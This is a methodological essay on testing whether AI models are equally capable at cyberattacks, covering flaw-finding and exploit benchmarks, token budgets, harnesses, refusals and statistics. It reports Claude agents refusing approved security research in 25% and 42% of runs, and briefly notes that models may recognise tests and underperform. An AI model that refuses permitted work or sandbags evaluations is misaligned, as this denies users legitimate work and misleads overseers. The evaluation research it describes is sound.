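Given the whole FreeBSD file, GPT-5.4 picked out the right function and explained part of the problem in two of eight runs. Opus 4.6 named something else first in every run, but later identified the right function in seven. Given only that function, both models explained part of the problem in all eight runs. On the OpenBSD flaw, Opus 4.6 failed in all eight runs with the whole file, but partly succeeded in all eight with only the relevant function, describing at least two of the flaw's three components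 each time.

Semgrep's test has weaknesses too. Giving a model the whole file is still a hint, because a real search starts with thousands of files. Mythos Preview was not among the five models, so the test does not compare it with them directly. Eight runs are also very few. Fort's *System Over Model* reports that Anthropic ranked the files by how promising they looked, ran many copies of the model at once and put the price in the tens of thousands of dollars. Opus 4.6 might have found the flaws in a search on that scale.

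AISLE had already begun to search without picking out the code first. It wrote a simple scanner that sends every file in a codebase to a cheap model, along with advice about common errors in such code, and then has the model review each finding several times. Five of the six models it tried found the showcase flaw in at least two of three runs when given the whole FreeBSD file. The better harness let small models do what Opus 4.6 could not with a plain prompt in Semgrep's test.

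But the team knew about that flaw when it built the scanner, so new flaws are better evidence. It ran the scanner over roughly 35,000 files of the FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system, and got hundreds of candidates. People and coding assistants reviewed the best 30 to 40, and a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed a real bug among them. The model use that weekend cost less than $100 in total. The results Fort published do not include the subtler OpenBSD flaw.

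In June 2026, Fort argued in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that AISLE's full product matches Mythos at finding new flaws. He relied on the credit that software projects give to whoever reports a flaw. In FreeBSD, AISLE and Anthropic were each credited with three flaws. In the April release of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the web's traffic, AISLE was credited with five flaws and Anthropic with one of the same five. Fort said he was not claiming to match Mythos at writing exploits. Anyone can check these credits, and AISLE does not control them. But they do not show how hard each company looked, and Fort concedes that he cannot know how much of OpenSSL Anthropic searched.

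AISLE also compares a product with a model. It argues that the expertise built into its system matters more than the model inside it. If so, a criminal who downloads the same cheap model will not get AISLE's results from it, and equal performance by the two systems is poor evidence of how dangerous that model is.

Both companies reached conclusions that suit what they sell. AISLE considers the system more important than the model, and it sells the system. Semgrep concluded that models do best when conventional code analysis first points them at suspicious places, and it admitted that it welcomed this result. Both published material from their tests, so outsiders can check the work.

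They also agree that generating exploits is a separate matter from finding flaws. In SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*, Semgrep's chief technology officer, Drew Dennison, described a test in which GLM-5.2 beat Claude models at finding one common type of web flaw, by 39% to 37% on a score that penalises both missed flaws and false alarms. In the same interview, in the summer of 2026, he said that no open-weight model was close to Mythos at generating exploits. GLM-5.3 has since turned published security fixes into working exploits for Firefox (Lee, 2026, *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*).

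### Turning a known flaw into an exploit

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) is useful for parity claims because it records how far a model gets with each flaw. It sorts 16 abilities into five levels, with level 1 the most severe. Each model receives the source code, a description of the flaw and the official fix. It then has three attempts of up to 300 turns, where a turn is one round of thinking and one action. The hardest part is escaping the sandbox in Chrome's V8 engine, a walled-off area of memory that is supposed to contain any damage.

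For four of the nine models, the table gives the number of flaws, out of 41, on which the model reached each level in at least one attempt.

| Level | What the model achieved | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Ran the flawed code | 41 | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| 4 | Triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 | 24 | 16 |
| 3 | Gained some control inside the sandbox | 35 | 13 | 12 | 0 |
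| 2 | Got information or control beyond the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Took over the program's flow | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Achieved arbitrary code execution | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A tester who looked only at level 5 would call all four models equal. Lee and Brumley treat that level as a floor, because the official fix points straight at the flawed lines. At level 4, GPT-5.5 is already behind Mythos Preview but still triggers about three-quarters as many flaws. At the top the count is 18 to 0. (With OpenAI's own harness, GPT-5.5 did achieve arbitrary code execution on one flaw.)

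The levels also matter when interpreting the joint test of Kimi K3 that CAISI and AISI published in July 2026, a week after the model's launch. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2, which scored 24% and had been the best open-weight model at hacking until then. However, Kimi K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models achieved it on an average of 20.

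A single percentage can hide that difference. Epoch AI scores ExploitBench by the average share of the 16 abilities that a model reaches, counting arbitrary code execution as all 16. A model that reached all five abilities in levels 5 and 4 on every flaw, but none beyond them, would score 5/16, or 31%. A model that achieved arbitrary code execution on 13 of the 41 flaws and nothing on the other 28 would score 13/41, or 32%. The two models would get nearly the same score, but only the second can take over a browser's engine. A model could even score 15/16, or 94%, without ever running its own code on the target.

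The two institutes also ran Kimi K3 ten times on The Last Ones, the 32-step range. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack once, while the best closed models had completed it in six or seven runs out of ten.

These results are strong evidence against any claim that Kimi K3 equalled the best models in July. They would still support a warning, because Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. That run also shows that an attacker can finish this range without the skill needed to break out of V8's sandbox. Judging models only by whether they had ever completed the range would have grouped Kimi K3 with four closed models that were far better at building exploits.

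CAISI called the assessment preliminary. The way Moonshot AI hosted the model limited which tests the institutes could run, so they estimated its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, and the estimate has a wider margin of error than those for other models. This makes the exact size of the gap uncertain, but it casts much less doubt on whether there is a gap.

### Single skills and long attacks

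Also in July, AISI compared open-weight models with older closed ones on two kinds of task. On 70 narrow tasks, each testing a specific skill, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February 2026. On cyber ranges, it performed only about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI therefore put GLM-5.2 between four and seven months behind the leading closed models.

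DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, had a larger drop in relative performance. It was comparable to Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks but did worse than the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5 on The Last Ones.

GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones until step 11 and then stalled. If the range had ended there, AISI would have found the two models equal on long attacks as well.

AISI rightly treats the range comparison as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks. If a model happens to do badly on one obstacle in a range, it will face that obstacle in all ten runs, whereas one odd task among 70 hardly affects the average. But only 8 of the 70 narrow tasks are at expert level, and 43 are at the two easiest levels. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 matched at all four levels, though with only eight expert tasks it could easily have missed a moderate difference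 at expert level.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found a similar pattern in a different pair of models. GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol differed fairly little on single tasks, because both already did well on many of them. But on long scenarios, Astra succeeded 59% of the time and Sol 27%.

Two models with similar scores on single tasks can differ widely on a long attack. Suppose an attack has 32 independent steps and one failure ends the run. A model that succeeds at 98% of steps completes the attack about 52% of the time (0.98^32 ≈ 0.52), while a model that succeeds at 95% of steps completes it only about 19% of the time. A tester who saw scores of 98% and 95% on single tasks might well call the models equal. Real models can retry a failed step, so the effect is usually weaker in practice.

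Hints seem to help less with long attacks than with single flaws. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of simulated networks with graded hints, gave some agents the network's layout and the kinds of weakness it had. Several gained little because they still had to work out which machine each hint applied to and combine many steps.

Ranges can also hide differences in stealth, because they have no active defenders and no penalty for raising alarms. Suppose two models each complete the range in six of ten runs, but one triggers three alarms per run and the other triggers 200. Their completion rates are equal, but on a network with a competent security team, the noisy model might be locked out within minutes while the quiet one continues for days. Testers could record simulated alarms even when nobody responds to them, and report the number next to the completion rate. Ranges also contain a deliberately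 placed attack route, so they reveal little about what a model does when it has to judge whether a target is worth attacking.

### Scores near the ceiling

When a test is saturated, meaning both models solve nearly every task, the few remaining tasks cannot show how the models would do on harder ones. Their abilities may still differ, just as two people who both clear a one-metre bar may differ by half a metre in how high they can jump.

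The highest achievable score is often below 100%. In CyberGym, a model must crash a program by using a flaw that the test describes. Epoch AI found about 5% of the descriptions too vague, so it treated 95% as a perfect score, and it suspects the true maximum is lower still. The instructions are not very clear that the model must use only the described flaw. When any crash counts, leading models succeed more than 95% of the time, according to Anthropic. A gap of a few points between two such models may therefore reflect how they interpret the instructions. A tie may only mean that both have run out of tasks they can solve.

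When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the model was close to the ceiling on CyberGym, and Cheng and colleagues write that no public exploit test at that time was hard enough for it. ExploitBench and ExploitGym appeared the following month and showed a large gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

A low ceiling can also make a test look less saturated than it is. ExploitGym's 898 flaws were not selected for being exploitable, and its makers told Epoch AI that 60 to 70% of them probably allow arbitrary code execution. Epoch AI therefore set the ceiling at 65%, or about 584 flaws. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5%, as reported in Radar Digital's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym* (2026). If Epoch AI's estimate is right, that is about three-quarters of what a perfect model would score.

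In May 2026, the best model achieved arbitrary code execution on 18 of ExploitBench's 41 flaws. By the start of September, GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score. OpenAI was worried about contamination (a model having seen the test material during training), so it built an internal version from newer flaws. The security company Penligent reproduces the results. On the public test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% and Astra 100%. On 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended, Sol scored 11.5% and Astra 39.0%.

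Sol scored nearly four-fifths as high as Astra on the public test, but less than a third as high on the newer flaws. Contamination may explain the difference, and the newer flaws may also be harder. Either way, the public test understated the gap. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a warning from Stanford University's annual AI Index that tests "intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months."

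Scores near zero are just as uninformative, because they can hide a clear difference between two models. When Semgrep gave models the whole OpenBSD file, neither Opus 4.6 nor Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the flaw in any of eight runs. When given only the function containing the flaw, Opus 4.6 identified most of it every time, while Gemini still identified none of it.

### Tests of open-ended discovery

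In June 2026, Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code. Testers have found such benchmarks hard to build because the most interesting result is a flaw nobody knew about, which an answer key cannot include.

Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by specifying what each app must guarantee instead of listing its known flaws. One of their apps, Home Assistant, can unlock the front door when the owner's phone arrives home, so only the app should be able to report where the phone is. After an attack, a program checks whether the recorded location has changed. If it has, the attack succeeded, whichever flaw the agent used. The team wrote 495 of these checks, called probes, for 13 apps and hid them from the agents.

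Building and running the test uncovered 23 previously unreported flaws, 12 of which the apps' maintainers have confirmed so far. Across all settings, the agent using GPT-5.6 Sol found 14 distinct flaws, while the one using GLM-5.2 found 6. The scores of the two agents using Claude models are harder to interpret because they partly measure safeguards. One agent refused in 25% of its runs and the other in 42%, even though Anthropic had approved the researchers' access for security work. A failed attack also does not prove that an app is safe, since the agent may have broken a rule that no probe checked.

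Other recent tests remove different amounts of help:

- *SEC-bench Pro* (2026) gives the agent the type of flaw and the files to review. Agents nevertheless found two unknown flaws in V8 during the test, one of which earned a $20,000 reward from Google's Chrome programme.
- *SWE-Test* (2026) splits discovery into parts. In its simplest mode, the model sees only the source code and has to work out an input that would reach a chosen point in the program.
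- BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* (2026) uses 100 private web targets and gives no source code or hints. A model has to complete four stages to solve one. In late November the best model, Claude Opus 5, had solved 22 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 12, so the test has plenty of room at the top.
- Irregular's FrontierCyber sets models loose on real, current products. GPT-6 Astra found a flaw in an up-to-date mobile device that let an app change or delete text messages without permission.

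BB Arena's makers also sell practice targets for training AI models. They say that models cannot have trained on the test's private targets, but a buyer's model may have trained on very similar ones.

Open-ended tests are expensive. On ExploitBench, which is not fully open-ended, an attempt by Mythos Preview cost $204 on average. At that price, three attempts at each of 41 flaws cost about $25,000 for one model. Ranges are cheaper to run (AISI estimates roughly $85 for each long run with Opus 4.5 or 4.6), but experts have to build them first. When the flaws are unknown, people also have to sort real findings from false alarms, as AISLE's team did with its 30 to 40 candidates, and report the real ones to the maintainers.

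Scoring is a more serious difficulty. If two models each find three new flaws in the same program, but one finds minor bugs and the other finds ways to take over the machine, the equal counts are very weak evidence of equal ability. Even equally severe flaws may be different ones. In MobileCybench, when the five agents worked without the source code, three of them each found a flaw that no other agent found. The counts are also small, so luck strongly affects them.

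These are good reasons not to run an open-ended test for every comparison, and a cheaper test often settles the matter. Once Kimi K3 had achieved arbitrary code execution on none of 41 flaws, while the best models had done so on about 20, nobody needed an open-ended test to reject the claim that they were equal at building exploits. The expensive tests are worth paying for when two models have tied on every cheaper test and someone wants to act on the tie, for example by relaxing a model's safeguards. The cost is small compared with that of training a leading model. Probes like those in MobileCybench do much of the scoring, and testers can weight each finding by severity. A tester who still cannot afford such a test can make a narrower claim, such as "equal at building exploits for known browser flaws".

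### Rules for choosing tasks

The tasks should include the most severe outcome that the claim covers, and evaluators should report results for it separately. If the claim is that two models are equally able to attack companies, the tasks should include complete attacks. If the claim is about exploits, they should include arbitrary code execution. An average over easier tasks should never replace the separate result, because a model can score well on average without ever achieving the most severe outcome.

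Before comparing two models, testers should have an expert or a stronger model attempt the tasks to find out which are solvable. Each of the two models should then fail a fair number of the solvable tasks. If either solves nearly all of them, the test can still show that the other is worse, but it cannot establish that they are equal. When arguing for parity, testers should also exclude tasks that neither model ever solves, since those only add ties at zero.

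Testers should not give the models hints that a real attacker would lack. For a claim about finding new flaws, they should not name the function, the file or the type of error. For a claim about exploiting known flaws, they can provide the official fix, because attackers can read it too. Lee found that GLM-5.3 could build exploits from Firefox fixes before users had received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. If testers have to give a hint to get any successes, they should run the same tasks with and without it and publish both results.

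Testers should keep some tasks private and replace them regularly. A public test can end up in training data, and a developer can practise on it without meaning to cheat. If a tester has no private tasks, flaws that became public after both models' training data ended are a good substitute. Outsiders cannot inspect private tasks for mistakes or bias, but a tester can reduce this problem by publishing a few examples and letting a second organisation run the full set under confidentiality.

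## Getting each model's best performance

Even on well-chosen tasks, a model can fail at something it is able to do. It may run out of tokens, lose track of its earlier work or refuse to help. A score is therefore only a lower bound on ability. It falls short of the model's best possible performance by an unknown amount, and a comparison of two models involves two such shortfalls:

measured gap between A and B = true gap − (A's shortfall − B's shortfall)

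Suppose two models could each solve 60% of a set of tasks. A poor set-up lowers model A's score by only 5 points, because the tester knows that model well, but lowers model B's by 20. The models score 55% and 40%, and the tester reports a gap that does not exist. Now suppose that model B could solve 75% of the tasks. With the same shortfalls, both models score 55%, and the tester wrongly reports that they are equally capable. A reader could not detect either mistake from the scores alone.

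### Two fair comparisons

A tester can give both models the same tools, prompts and budget, or give each model the set-up that suits it best. Both approaches are fair, but they can produce different results. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, does not measure a dangerous capability, but it illustrates the difference well because its makers, ARC Prize, run models both ways.

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% in the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 79% in the standard set-up. The leaderboard in ARC Prize's *Results* lists Astra's 100% alongside 97.72% for Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 is therefore almost 9 points ahead in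 the standard set-up but about 2 points behind on the leaderboard. With a margin of 5 points, the two models would count as equal on the leaderboard but clearly different in the standard set-up.

To show that a new model is *no more capable than* a reference model, testers need the best set-up for each, especially the new model. If the new model's set-up is weaker than it could be, the claim looks better supported than it is. A shortfall in the reference model's set-up matters less, because it makes the new model look relatively stronger and the claim harder to establish.

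Testing both models with the same set-up is usually enough to show that a new model is *at least as capable as* a reference model, because a better set-up could only raise the new model's score. That set-up should be the one in which the reference model produced the results that worried people, since matching a reference model held back by a weaker set-up proves little. Showing that two models are *equal* requires testing each with its best set-up, because underperformance by either could hide a real difference.

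### Computing budget

AISI's main study of how scores change with the number of tokens a model may use is *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). It compared up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with five runs per task. Two benchmarks test hacking: a set of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with a limit of 50 million tokens per run, and The Last Ones, with a limit of 100 million. When a run grew too long for the model's working memory, the harness replaced the older parts with a summary. The study then plotted how much each model had achieved by each point in the token budget.

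On the capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million. The other two had levelled off, the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 at a low level and the newer version of Mythos Preview at a high one.

Extra tokens do not help on every task. On a set of hard medical conversations, raising the budget from 16,000 tokens to 10 million added only 0.3 points, while on research-level mathematics, raising it from 1 million to 10 million added about 12 points. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that tokens help when a model can use them to search, revise and check its work. Hacking fits that description because a model can run its exploit and see whether it works.

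Newer models also tend to gain more from larger token budgets. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with Irregular from March 2026, found that recent models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers typically allow. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when AISI raised the limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget raised success rates by roughly the same number of percentage points.

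In the invented example below, both models solve 20% of tasks with 2 million tokens, but each doubling of the token budget adds 2 percentage points for model A and 5 for model B.

| Tokens per task | Model A | Model B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 20% | 20% | 0 points |
| 8 million | 24% | 30% | 6 points |
| 32 million | 28% | 40% | 12 points |
| 128 million | 32% | 50% | 18 points |

With a 10-point margin, a tester would report parity if they stopped at 8 million tokens but not if they continued to 32 million.

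For example, a low token limit would have made GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 look equal on The Last Ones, because the test would have ended before GLM-5.2 stalled at step 11. No model in AISI's tests completed the range with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a tester who set the limit at 20 million and counted only completed attacks would have given every model the same score of zero.

A larger token budget can greatly raise estimates of a model's ability. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the length of hacking task that one recent model could complete with 80% reliability rose from about 40 minutes of human working time with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research, which is outside government, found the same effect in a study where a similar estimate for GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the model's token budget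 rose from 2 million to 10 million.

A budget that is too small therefore usually makes the models look closer than they are, because it understates the newer model's capabilities. But a tie can also remain when the budget is larger. AISI repeated its July 2026 comparison of open and closed models on narrow tasks, using 96 tasks instead of 70 and 50 million tokens per task instead of 2.5 million. Each open-weight model still matched the same closed models, which makes the tie on narrow skills much more convincing than the original result did.

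The same number of tokens costs more on some models than on others. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI estimated that a run of 100 million tokens costs about $85 for Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with $85 could therefore run Opus 4.6 once or V4-Pro 71 times. Comparing the models at equal tokens understates what that attacker could do with V4-Pro, although the extra runs help little if the model gets stuck at the same step every time. Testers can plot the same results against both tokens and dollars with almost no extra work.

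### The harness

The large difference between Astra's two scores has a cause that OpenAI had already identified with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. Once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

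OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries, as it does in its own products. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize found the same effect in its own tests of GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% in the standard harness, for about $26,000, and 99.9% in the adapted one, for about $19,000. The adapted harness produced the higher score for less money, so a larger budget would have been a poor substitute for a better harness.

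ARC Prize has good reason to keep testing every model with the same minimal harness, since nobody can then attribute a high score to clever software around the model. But the same harness can leave models short of their best performance by different amounts. Models score lower if they were trained to rely on features the harness lacks, or if testers have spent years refining it on another company's models. This error can create a gap between two models' scores or hide a real one, depending on which model the harness suits.

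AISI admitted that its July 2026 comparison probably understated the open-weight models' capabilities slightly, so their true lag may be a little shorter than the reported four to seven months. Correcting for this would strengthen a warning that open models are catching up, but it would weaken any argument that cites the lag as evidence that an open-weight model is safe to release.

A tester with enough time can run each model in a shared harness and again in the one its developer recommends, then publish both scores. The shared-harness scores support claims about how the models compare in the same set-up, and the higher of each model's two scores supports claims about how they compare at their best.

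### Attempts, prompts and settings

A model that solves a task in 30% of attempts will solve it at least once in five independent attempts 83% of the time (1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 0.83). If one laboratory reports the average over all attempts and another reports whether any of five succeeded, two equal models could score 30% and 83%. When any success counts, more attempts raise the score, so a model given fewer attempts looks weaker than an equal model given more.

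Testers also have to decide how to divide a fixed token budget among attempts. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten short ones with the same total number of tokens, on their five benchmarks outside hacking. Ten short runs were more likely on average to produce at least one success, but newer models benefited less. On the mathematics benchmark, which had only twelve problems, three of the newer models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. A protocol with many short attempts may therefore narrow the measured gap between an older model and a newer one that is better at long work.

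Telling a model whether its answers are right can also raise its score. On a set of difficult academic questions, letting models resubmit added 25 points when the tester told them whether each answer was right, and 9 points when the tester did not. In many hacking tasks, the model can tell from the target whether its attempt worked. When it can't, a model that is told its answer was wrong has an advantage over one that isn't told.

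Prompts also have to suit the model. A tester who has worked mostly with Claude models will tend to write prompts that suit those models, and will underestimate other models. The simplest remedy is to spend a similar number of hours on prompts for each model, using practice tasks that do not count towards the result.

Settings can also affect a model's score. Many models let the user choose how much they reason before they act. In ARC Prize's standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at the highest setting, 17.5% at the "low" one, and 35.2% with reasoning turned off, so testers cannot assume that scores rise steadily with the setting. In the adapted harness, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting. Testers should therefore choose a harness before they tune anything else.

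### Refusals and safeguards

An automatic scorer usually records a refusal as a failure, which makes a cautious model look incapable. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case from OpenAI's study of its open-weight model gpt-oss. The released model scored zero on a set of written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained it to stop refusing and to use a web browser better, it scored above the human experts.

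Ignoring refusals favours the less restricted model. It can make a careful developer's model look equal to, or worse than, a weaker model that refuses nothing. Testers who cannot get versions without refusals should at least count refusals separately. Suppose a model solves 45 of 100 tasks, fails 30 and refuses 25. Its score is 45% if refusals count as failures and 60% if the refused tasks are left out. The 60% may be too high, because the model may have refused the most dangerous tasks, which are often also the hardest. The results show only that, without refusals, the model would have solved between 45 and 70 of the tasks.

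The safeguards around a model cause the same error. To support a claim about ability, testers should turn them off for both models. When CAISI and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, its safeguards did not interfere, and the testers disabled the safeguards around the American closed models, so the gap they found is not a side effect of filtering. To support a claim about what the public can do with two products, testers should leave the safeguards on and try equally hard to bypass them on both.

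A model may also recognise a test or underperform in it, which weakens any claim that its ability is low.

### Further training and the gpt-oss study

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, so testing only the released version may understate the danger. Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues at the company estimated the worst case by doing such training themselves. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a seven-figure dollar computing budget, but without the means to build a similar model from scratch.

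They first trained the model to comply with harmful requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it did as well as before on a general science test. They then trained it further in two areas:

- In biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist material, including laboratory protocols with planted mistakes for it to find.
- In hacking, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag tasks and blocked websites that contained the solutions. They kept the professional-level tasks for the final test.

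In biology, they compared the result with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse, and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. In hacking, they compared it only with o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level in both areas.

On OpenAI's four biology tests, the further-trained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the other three. On tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, the two models scored about the same on average. Gpt-oss generally scored highest among the open-weight models, but its lead was often small or within the margin of error.

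The hacking training barely helped. Scores on the professional tasks rose by less than the statistical uncertainty and stayed below o3's. The researchers also tried other training methods and ways of picking the best of several proposed actions, but none added more than four percentage points. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, so refusals were not hiding any ability, and most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. Every model scored zero on the cyber ranges unless it received hints.

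The researchers estimated that gpt-oss could solve 75% of the professional tasks through simple repetition, but would need 367 attempts per task. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching downloaded code for flaws, but doing so would be risky on a live network where he wants to stay unnoticed.

According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the High level in either area even after this training. The findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

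The study is a good example of how to support a "no more capable than" claim because most of the extra effort went into the new model, gpt-oss. It got further training and o3 did not, yet o3 still scored higher on most tests. Better elicitation of o3 would only have increased its lead.

The comparison with the other open-weight models is harder to interpret because they received no further training and lacked the same tools. The small lead of gpt-oss may therefore partly reflect OpenAI's effort, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledge. This error would exaggerate what gpt-oss adds, so it is on the cautious side for a decision about releasing the model. But the same figures would be poor evidence that Kimi K2 was less dangerous than gpt-oss.

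The estimate of the worst case may also be too low, because the training dataset was fairly small and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and the harness was simple. The scores of zero on the cyber ranges also do not show which model was closer to succeeding.

OpenAI had also cut several biology datasets roughly in half before the original training. This made little visible difference to gpt-oss's biology scores, so an attacker might gain little by putting the material back. An attacker might gain more if the filter was stricter, like the one Moonshot AI applied to hacking data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Testers could find out by training the filtered model on the kind of data that was removed.

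METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the study's methods before the release and made 17 recommendations. In four of the most urgent, which concerned elicitation, METR advised OpenAI to plot performance against computing budget, separate refusals from lack of ability, state the attacker's resources, and train on material closer to the hardest biology test. METR considers all four implemented, although OpenAI supplied the plots for only one test. OpenAI did not publish the scores that would have put the model at the High level. It told METR that it had fixed internal thresholds in advance, but did not share them.

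METR's review was not fully independent, because METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and OpenAI had to approve the published account. METR also did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights. Its advice on elicitation is still sound, and most of it applies equally well to comparing two closed models.

### When to stop

Testers can always try another prompt or a larger budget, so they need a rule for stopping. A reasonable one is to keep raising the effort until the gains flatten for both models:

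1. Choose a harness, prompts and settings for each model on practice tasks, spending about the same number of hours on each.
2. Keep doubling the token budget until the score stops rising, or until the cost exceeds what the attacker in the claim could afford.
3. Once the curve is flat, change something else, such as the harness or the way attempts share the budget. If the weights are public, try further training. If the score rises, go back to step 2.
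4. Stop when neither model improves.

Step 3 is necessary because a curve can flatten for reasons unrelated to ability, such as a time limit or a harness that loses the model's notes.

McFadyen and colleagues offer a way to decide whether a curve is flat. They look at the last doubling of the budget and work out how fast the score is still rising:

gain per tenfold increase = (score at full budget − score at half budget) / log₁₀(2)

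They describe growth as weak when a tenfold increase in tokens adds less than 1 percentage point to the success rate. If a model solves 40% of tasks within 25 million tokens and 43% within 50 million, the gain is 3 / log₁₀(2), or about 10 points per tenfold increase, which is well above the threshold. The threshold is strict. With 355 runs (71 tasks, five runs each), one success in the second half of the token budget produces a gain of 0.9 points and two produce 1.9, so growth counts as weak only if at most one run succeeds that late. A tester with a wide margin can accept faster growth, as long as another tenfold increase would be unlikely to push the gap between the models past the margin.

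If the reference model's curve has flattened at 50% and the new model's is at 48% and still rising, the tester cannot rule out that the new model is more capable. If neither curve flattens within an attacker's budget, the tester can still claim parity at that budget, for example "equal at 100 million tokens per run", but should not extend the claim to the models' full ability.

Irregular proposes measuring the average cost of a success, which helps testers choose a token budget for each run. The cost is high when the budget is too small for any run to succeed, falls as some runs start to succeed, and rises again when the extra tokens mostly prolong hopeless runs. Once a run passes the budget with the lowest average cost, an attacker would usually do better to start a new one. But models solve some tasks only with a larger budget, so testers who want to support a "no more capable than" claim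 should test beyond that point.

The main objection to such a rule is its cost, which is modest for most of the work. In AISI's March 2026 study, a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, so 355 runs would cost around $3,600 per model. Ten runs of The Last Ones at $85 each would add $850. Newer models may cost more to run, and experts' time certainly costs more. Further training on the scale of the gpt-oss study is far more expensive and probably worthwhile only before an irreversible step, such as releasing a very capable model's weights.

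Whatever effort testers make, they should publish the curve, cost and hours of work for each model. Current reporting is poor. Of 61 sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked for results on their five benchmarks outside hacking, including developers' own reports and public leaderboards, 42 gave no token budget. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", based on whether a larger budget still lets a model complete harder tasks. Until such standards exist, readers should treat a tie without a published curve as applying only to the set-up tested, and be especially cautious when the testers wanted a tie.

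## Computing how many runs are needed

Even after careful elicitation, every measured success rate depends partly on chance. If testers repeated the exercise, each model might complete one more attack or two fewer.

The usual way to allow for luck is a significance test. Testers assume the two models are equally capable and calculate how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one they measured. If the answer is below 5%, they call the gap statistically significant. If it is higher, they report "no significant difference", and readers often take that to mean the models are equal.

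A finding of "no significant difference" means only that the test could not tell the two models apart. A bathroom scale accurate to within 5 kilograms may show the same weight for two people who differ by 3 kilograms. The less testing someone does, the more likely they are to get this finding. With only two runs per model, no gap can be significant, even if one model succeeds both times and the other fails both times.

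In the spring results on The Last Ones, Mythos Preview completed three of ten runs and GPT-5.5 completed two. A confidence interval shows which true gaps in success rate fit the results reasonably well. Here, the 95% interval runs from about −26 to +44 percentage points (by Newcombe's method, which works well for small samples). The two models may be equal, but Mythos Preview may also be 44 points better, or GPT-5.5 26 points better.

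Ten runs are too few to prove a fairly large gap, either. The newer version of Mythos Preview completed six of its ten runs and GPT-5.5 completed three, but the interval for the difference ran from about −12 to +60 points, which includes zero. The exploit-building tests gave better evidence that Mythos Preview was ahead. It achieved arbitrary code execution on 18 of 41 flaws, and GPT-5.5 achieved it on none. In its work on token budgets, AISI acknowledges that its samples are too small to estimate true success rates precisely.

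### The equivalence test

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the person claiming parity. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) states, "Equivalence must be demonstrated." Testers choose a margin *m* before they start and assume that the true gap is at least that large. They need enough evidence to reject that assumption.

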